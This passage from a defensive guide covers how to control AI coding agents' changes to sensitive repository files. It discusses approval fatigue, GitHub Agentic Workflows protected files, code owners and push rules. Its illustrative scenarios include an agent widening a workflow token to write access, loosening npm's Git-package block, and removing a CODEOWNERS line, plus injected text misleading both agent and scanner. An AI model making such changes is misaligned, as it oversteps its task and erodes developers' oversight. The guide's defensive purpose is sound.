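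### Prompts and approval fatigue

Adding more prompts may not lead to more review. Anthropic's article from early 2026 reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of these requests may be harmless, but users don't approve everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

The test with 1,053 people gives better evidence of fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, but the drop is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which developers described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry.

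People who get too many prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information, with some reports in both groups. Because the paper examined only reports of incidents, these counts don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

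Users who see fewer prompts can still supervise the agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of approving each step. This is harder with a sensitive file, because a bad line may have no visible effect during the session.

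*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of different agents and rates diff previews among the most informative. Most prompts show only a raw command, such as `npm install`, while a diff of `.npmrc` shows the new registry.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies on the assumption that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue, so a team can't use the simulation to decide how many prompts are too many.

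A short list of sensitive files fits this advice because the prompts are rare and show a diff. Workflows are good candidates for an ask rule, since Ghaleb found CI changes in only about 7% of agent pull requests. If agents change `package.json` several times a day, developers may soon approve the prompt by habit, and reviewing the file carefully in the pull request may work better.

### What each tool stops for by default

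The table covers the usual starting modes, which are auto in Claude Code and Manual permissions for Copilot in VS Code. "Not named" means Microsoft's release notes don't clearly include the file, so a team should add a pattern for it.

| File | Claude Code | VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| CI workflows | No check at the edit, but the classifier checks commits and pushes | Not named |
| `.env` | No check | Asks the user |
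| `.envrc` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| `package.json` and lockfiles | No check | Not named |
| `.npmrc` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| `.gitconfig` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Hooks in `.git` | Classifier decides | Not named |
| Shared hooks | Classifier decides for `.husky`, no check for `.githooks` | Not named |
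| `.vscode/settings.json` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| `.mcp.json` | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Cloud and Docker settings in the home directory | Classifier decides | Asks the user |

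## Review before merge: protected files, code owners and permission to run workflows

The prompts in Claude Code and VS Code cover edits in a developer's own session. An agent on GitHub's servers may work with no developer watching and deliver its changes as a pull request, so the repository needs its own rules about who must approve changes to sensitive files and when edited workflows may run. GitHub has several such controls, some of which apply only to one of its own agents and others to everyone who pushes.

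### How GitHub Agentic Workflows applies an agent's changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A team describes a recurring job, such as working out why a build failed, in a Markdown file, and GitHub's compiler turns it into an ordinary CI workflow.

The agent can read the repository but can't write to it. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assumed that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they also keep secrets away from it. The agent can only record the changes it wants, and other jobs deal with them after it has finished:

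1. The system exports the agent's commits to a file.
2. A detection job scans the file. An AI model looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains.
3. A job with write access compares the names of the changed files with the team's rules.
4. If the rules allow it, this job applies the changes to a new branch and opens a pull request, which is a draft by default.

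The scan normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. The comparison of file names doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so wording in the pull request can't prevent it from detecting that a workflow has changed. However, it can't determine whether the edit is good or bad.

### Which files the system protects

GitHub publishes the list of protected files:

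| Kind of file | Examples |
|---|---|
| Package manifests and lockfiles, in any folder | `package.json`, `package-lock.json`, `pnpm-lock.yaml`, `go.mod`, `requirements.txt` |
| Workflows and other repository settings | Everything in `.github/` |
| Shared Git hooks | `.githooks/`, `.husky/` |
| The list of code owners, in any folder | `CODEOWNERS` |
| Instructions and settings for agents | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.agents/` |
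| Common documentation at the top level | `README.md`, `SECURITY.md` |
| Any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot | `.vscode/`, `.devcontainer/` |

Unlike Claude Code's protected paths, this list includes workflows and `package.json`. The rule for dot folders also covers folders that don't exist yet, so nobody has to update the list when a new tool adds its own settings folder.

But that rule applies to folders, and `.npmrc`, `.env` and `.envrc` are single files. GitHub's list includes none of them, though it includes `bunfig.toml` and `NuGet.Config`, which hold similar settings for Bun and .NET. An agent that adds a registry line to `.npmrc` and changes no listed file would therefore open an ordinary pull request. The list also omits scripts in ordinary folders, such as a `scripts/test.sh` that a workflow might call.

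The `protected-files` setting lets a team remove files from the protected list but not add them. A team can instead use `excluded-files`, which drops an agent's changes to the named files before the pull request is created. This is easy to confuse with `exclude`, an option inside `protected-files` that lets the agent change the named files without triggering the protection. GitHub describes `excluded-files` in terms of Git patches, but the system now packages changes in another Git format by default, so a team that wants to keep `.npmrc` out of agents' pull requests should test the setting first.

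### What happens to a protected change

When a patch touches a protected file, the result depends on the team's policy:

| Policy | What the job does | What a person then does |
|---|---|---|
| `request-review` | Opens the pull request with a warning at the top and submits a review that requests changes | Reads the change and decides whether to merge it |
| `blocked` | Refuses the whole patch and reports which files caused the refusal | Makes the edit personally or changes the policy |
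| `fallback-to-issue` | Opens an issue with instructions instead of a pull request | Creates the pull request if the change is acceptable |
| `allowed` | Opens the pull request as usual | Follows the repository's normal review |

The November 2026 version of GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* gives `request-review` as the current default. In May, GitHub's page on pull requests gave `blocked`. The reference is more reliable because it is newer and GitHub generates it from the schema that validates teams' settings. A team that relied on the older page when setting up its agents, and expects the system to refuse these changes, should set `blocked` in its configuration.

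The new default is more convenient because updating `package.json` no longer causes the agent's other work to fail. But the protected change now reaches a pull request that somebody can merge, and a review that requests changes prevents the merge only if the branch's rules require approval. The system does not automatically merge these pull requests, even when its own review fails to post, which can happen if the same bot opened the pull request.

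GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether, with `fallback-to-issue`, the job pushes the agent's branch before it opens the issue. By default, such a push doesn't start any workflows, because GitHub Actions ignores pushes that a workflow makes with its ordinary token. Teams that supply a second token so that tests run on agents' pull requests should check whether the job pushes the branch.

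#### Allowing only certain files

A separate setting, `allowed-files`, limits the agent to a fixed set of files. Suppose the web shop's team has an agent that only writes release notes and documentation:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - CHANGELOG.md
      - docs/**
    protected-files:
      policy: blocked
      exclude:
        - CHANGELOG.md
```

The job refuses any patch that touches a file outside the two patterns, including ordinary source code. It checks the allowlist and the protected files independently, and a change has to pass both checks. `CHANGELOG.md` is on the protected list, so the team also has to exclude it from that list. `docs/CODEOWNERS` would match the allowlist, but the job would still refuse it as a protected file.

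GitHub warns that the allowlist limits the agent to the listed files and is not a list of exceptions. If a team adds `.github/workflows/*` to let an agent edit workflows, it also stops the agent from editing everything else. The setting suits narrow, repeated jobs better than broad ones such as a Node upgrade, which can touch so many files that an allowlist would restrict very little.

### The separate permission for workflow files

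Even under the `allowed` policy, the agent's pull request can't change a workflow if the job uses the ordinary token that GitHub creates for it. Writing to `.github/workflows/` requires the `workflows` permission, which GitHub doesn't allow that token to have, even if the workflow lists it under `permissions`.

A GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity and permissions on GitHub, can hold this permission. A team that wants agents to maintain its workflows has to set up an app, store the app's private key as a secret and set `allow-workflows: true`. The job then gets a short-lived token with the extra permission, while the agent still gets no write access. The compiler reports an error if the team uses that setting without an app.

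These steps make it unlikely that a team will grant the permission by accident, but they also add a valuable secret, the app's key, to the repository. Unless the team restricts access to the key, someone could edit another workflow to request it.

The restriction covers only workflow files, so the ordinary token can still push a change to a script that a workflow runs. It also doesn't apply to people's own credentials. The wfx-loot attacker changed workflows with stolen tokens, and an agent on a developer's laptop may push with a token that has the same rights.

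### Why workflows on Copilot's pull requests wait

GitHub also has its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which takes a task and opens a pull request. It can push to a branch in the repository, but by default no workflow runs on its changes until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares this to the treatment of outside contributors to open source projects.

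Requiring approval before workflows run protects secrets that Copilot can't otherwise reach. GitHub's *Build guardrails* explains that Copilot has no access to the repository's Actions secrets during its own session. A workflow that runs on Copilot's branch may have access to them, and it runs Copilot's code. GitHub therefore tells reviewers to inspect the changes before they approve the run, and to be "especially alert" to edits in `.github/workflows/`.

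In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators turn off the approval requirement for running workflows. Tests then start as soon as Copilot pushes, so the team gets results sooner and nobody has to approve the run. But the team loses the chance to read the code before it runs, and GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

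Whether this risk is acceptable depends on every secret that an edited workflow could request, including any not in use now. Turning approval off is reasonable for a repository that has no valuable secrets, limits its token's permissions and runs its tests on GitHub's temporary machines. A repository that can publish packages or deploy the web shop should normally keep approval on.

A team can also restrict who starts workflows across many repositories. The actor rules in GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* separate the right to contribute code from the right to run CI, and GitHub lists Copilot among the actors they can cover. Event rules can prohibit particular triggers, such as `pull_request_target`. An evaluation mode records what a rule would block without blocking it, which helps a team find legitimate jobs that the rule would break. The rules were still in public preview in August,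 according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

A person doesn't always have to approve a workflow run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists "approve a pending workflow run" among the actions that a team can let an agent take in GitHub Agentic Workflows. A team that allows this should check whether the agent can approve runs that contain another agent's workflow edits.

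### How code owner review works

A code owner is a person or team that reviews changes to particular files. Unlike Copilot's approval, code owner review applies to pull requests from people as well as agents. It consists of a file that names the owners and a branch rule that makes their approval mandatory.

The web shop's team could use this `CODEOWNERS` file:

```
*               @shop/developers
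package.json    @shop/platform
.npmrc          @shop/platform
/.husky/        @shop/platform
/scripts/       @shop/platform
/.github/       @shop/platform
```

Each line pairs a path with its owners. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that the last matching line applies, so the platform team owns `.npmrc` even though the first line also matches it. If someone moved the first line to the end, the developers would own every file.

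When someone opens a pull request, GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the base branch and requests reviews from the matching owners. It doesn't request these reviews for drafts. Pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows start as drafts by default, so the owners may not be notified until someone marks the pull request as ready for review.

By default, a CODEOWNERS file only requests reviews. To make GitHub block merges that lack an owner's approval, an administrator has to turn on "Require review from Code Owners" for the branch. Any one owner on the matching line can then approve, so a single careless approval satisfies the rule even if the line lists several owners.

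Code owners need write access to the repository. If a line in the CODEOWNERS file names someone who lacks it or a team that doesn't exist, GitHub assigns no owner. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax, but it shows these errors when someone opens the file on its website, so checking there after each edit is worthwhile.

Code owners are available for public repositories on free plans and for private repositories on paid plans.

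#### Why CODEOWNERS needs an owner

A pull request can't weaken its own review by editing `CODEOWNERS`, because GitHub uses the version on the base branch. But once somebody merges the edit, it applies to every later pull request. If an agent removes the line for `/.github/` while tidying up and a developer approves that as housekeeping, the next workflow change will need only a developer's approval.

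GitHub therefore advises teams to name an owner for `CODEOWNERS` itself or for the whole `.github` folder. The example does the latter, which covers `CODEOWNERS` only if the file is in that folder. GitHub looks for the file in `.github`, then at the top of the repository, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. If a team assigns an owner only to a top-level `CODEOWNERS`, a new one in `.github` would take precedence without any change to the owned file.

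#### Requiring a particular team

Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to given paths. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) gives the example of a rule requiring two approvals for workflow and YAML files. A ruleset is a group of such rules kept in the settings of a repository or organization, so an agent can't change it by editing files in a pull request. One ruleset can cover many repositories.

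GitHub presents the new rule as a supplement to `CODEOWNERS`. `CODEOWNERS` can name individuals and request optional reviews. The ruleset is the better choice when a change needs more than one approval.

### Rules that reject a push

All of these reviews happen after the agent's changes have reached a branch, but push rules apply before then. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that a team can block any push, to any branch, that changes files in given paths. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) suggests using push rules to limit changes to workflows.

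This would stop an agent from putting an edited workflow on a temporary branch, where code owner review normally doesn't apply. It would also block ordinary maintenance, so the team has to let some people bypass the rule. In August 2026, GitHub began testing a narrower exception. According to GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026), a rule can now apply everywhere in its scope except in paths the team chooses. A team could block changes to `.github/` but exempt the folder that holds bug report templates.

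GitHub offers push rules only for internal and private repositories on a paid plan and for forks of those repositories, according to *Available rules for rulesets*. Public open source projects, which receive the most contributions from strangers, have to rely on branch rules and on limits on who can run workflows.

The controls differ in what they do about a direct push, meaning one that doesn't go through a pull request:

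| Control | Direct push | Pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Protected files in GitHub Agentic Workflows | No effect on pushes outside the system | Covers changes that the system's own job applies |
| `workflows` permission | Stops the ordinary token from changing workflow files | Stops the push that would create the pull request |
| Approval of Copilot's workflow runs | No effect on other accounts | Holds the workflows until a person approves |
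| Required code owner or team review | Blocks pushes to the protected branch, unless the account can bypass the rule | Blocks the merge until the right people approve |
| Push rules on file paths | Reject the push on every branch | Reject the push that would supply the changes |
| Actor and event rules | Let the push through but can stop its workflows | Can stop the workflows but not the merge |

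The last three rows matter most for a team whose agents push under developers' accounts, because they don't depend on GitHub detecting that an agent made the change.

### One pull request through three levels of review

Suppose the web shop's team asks Copilot to move the project from Node 24 to Node 26. The team has a private repository and a short policy:

| Level | Files | Approval before merge |
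|---|---|---|
| Standard | Source code and tests | One developer |
| Owner | `package.json`, `.npmrc`, shared hooks, scripts that workflows call | One member of the platform team |
| Two-person | Everything in `.github/` | Two members of the platform team |

The `CODEOWNERS` file shown earlier enforces the first two levels, and a ruleset enforces the third. The policy also moves any change that adds a permission, a secret or an outside host to the two-person level. GitHub's path rules can't enforce this rule because they match file names, not contents, so the reviewer has to apply it.

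Copilot changes three files. In `src/dates.js`, it replaces a function that the new version no longer supports. In the test workflow, it changes the version number and one permission:

```diff
 permissions:
-  contents: read
+  contents: write
```

```diff
-          node-version: 24
+          node-version: 26
```

In `.npmrc`, it adds a line:

```diff
+allow-git=all
```

No workflow has run yet. A developer now has to read all three files, because clicking the approval button runs all three changes together. The workflow would start with its new permission, npm would follow `.npmrc` during the installation, and the tests would run the code in `src/dates.js`. The same questions apply to each file:

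| Question | `src/dates.js` | Test workflow | `.npmrc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add permissions or secrets? | No | Yes, the token could now write to the repository | No |
| Does it add hosts? | No | No | Yes, npm would accept packages from any Git host |
| Does it add commands? | No | No | Not directly, but a Git package can bring settings that run a program |
| Does it weaken a check? | No | No, the test step is the same | Yes, it turns off npm's block on Git packages |
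| Does the task need it? | Yes | Only the version number | Partly |

The developer asks Copilot why the tests need write access to the repository. Copilot might reply that an earlier version of its change saved a test report there. That reason no longer applies, so the developer asks Copilot to restore `contents: read`.

The `.npmrc` line takes more investigation. In this example, Node 26 comes with npm 12, which blocks Git packages and stops the installation. The developer finds that the project's own `package.json` names the only Git package involved, so the narrower setting, `allow-git=root`, is enough. This setting still permits an outside host that npm would otherwise block, so `.npmrc` now needs two approvals under the team's policy.

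Copilot pushes the corrections, and the workflows wait for approval again. This time the developer approves the run, and the tests pass. Two members of the platform team then review the workflow and `.npmrc`, while the developer's approval covers `src/dates.js`. The team should also set GitHub to dismiss earlier approvals when new commits arrive. Otherwise the platform team's approval would still count if Copilot changed the workflow again.

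The team could have asked for the `.npmrc` change in a separate pull request, where the reason for it would be easier to discuss. Splitting off the workflow change would help less, because the tests have to run on Node 26 to show that the fix in `src/dates.js` works.

### What existing written rules require

GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026) covers changes to compiled workflows in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The compiler compares an edited workflow with its previous version. It must warn about new secrets, third-party actions that the edit adds or removes, and a switch from the `pull_request` trigger to the riskier `pull_request_target`. If an agent ran the compiler, the warning should include an instruction to review these changes and describe them in the pull request.

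These are good items for a reviewer to look at first, but they leave out some changes. The compiler doesn't warn when an action the team already uses moves to a different version, although attackers have compromised widely used actions before. It also doesn't warn when an edit adds `pull_request_target` and keeps `pull_request`. All the warnings are advisory, and the person or agent running the compiler can skip them with `--approve`. A team that lets an agent compile workflows shouldn't let it use that option without asking.

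The instructions for agents in GitHub's public repository awesome-copilot contain a stricter rule. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, sometimes opens pull requests that change package manifests in `.github/workflows/`. The compiler generates those manifests from other files, so under the rule agents must never merge such pull requests directly. They must instead update the source files and compile again, because the next compilation would otherwise remove the update.

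The software consultancy SSW has a rule for pull requests in general, *Team as code owners*. It makes each repository's development team the default owner of all files, but gives `.github/` to a separate DevOps team that looks after builds and releases. SSW recommends naming teams instead of individuals because lists of individuals go out of date as people join and leave. Under this rule, an agent's workflow change goes to people who know the build system, whoever asked for the change.

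detection.fyi's *GitHub Actions Workflow Modification Blocked*, a copy of a detection rule from the company Elastic, also advises teams responding to a suspicious workflow change to require reviews for workflow files and to consider code owners for the workflow folder. None of these sources reports whether its rule has caught a harmful edit, so they are better evidence of common practice than of results.

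### Delay and approval by habit

Each required review adds waiting time. Soualhi and Suleiman found that agent pull requests with infrastructure changes often took longer to merge, though not in both of their datasets. With Copilot, a person may also have to approve workflow runs after each push, so five attempts to fix a test can mean five waits for approval. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) argues that "manual approval gates create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose", and proposes automatic limits on what agents can do.

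Automatic limits work well for changes that an agent never needs to make. An agent that writes release notes has no reason to edit a workflow, so a rule can block the edit without taking anyone's time. Automatic limits work less well for a Node upgrade, where the agent has to change the workflow and somebody has to read the diff to check that it changed only the right lines.

The amount of review work depends on which files the team chooses to cover. Covering only CI files adds little, because agents seldom change them. Adding `package.json` and lockfiles could multiply the reviews, because agents update dependencies often. If the platform team owned every file in the repository, it would have to review every pull request.

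Owners who receive too many requests will probably start to approve them by habit, as developers do with local prompts. Code owner rules can make this worse because the developer may assume the platform team has checked the workflow, while the platform team assumes the developer checked it before running the tests. GitHub records that both approved the pull request, but not which lines they read.

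The warning that GitHub Agentic Workflows adds under its new default could lose its effect in the same way. It appears for a changed `README.md` as well as for a changed workflow, and a team that sees it on most pull requests will learn to ignore it. Excluding ordinary documentation from the protected list makes the warning rarer, but this is safer if the team's agents don't take instructions from those documents.

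A team can check its own records for approvals given by habit. If the owners of `.github/` approved each of the last 50 changes within a minute and without a comment, either the changes were all trivial or nobody is reading them. Rereading a few of the merged diffs will usually show which. If they were trivial version updates, the team could require one approval when a script confirms that only a version number changed, and reserve the second reviewer for edits that add a permission, a host or a command.
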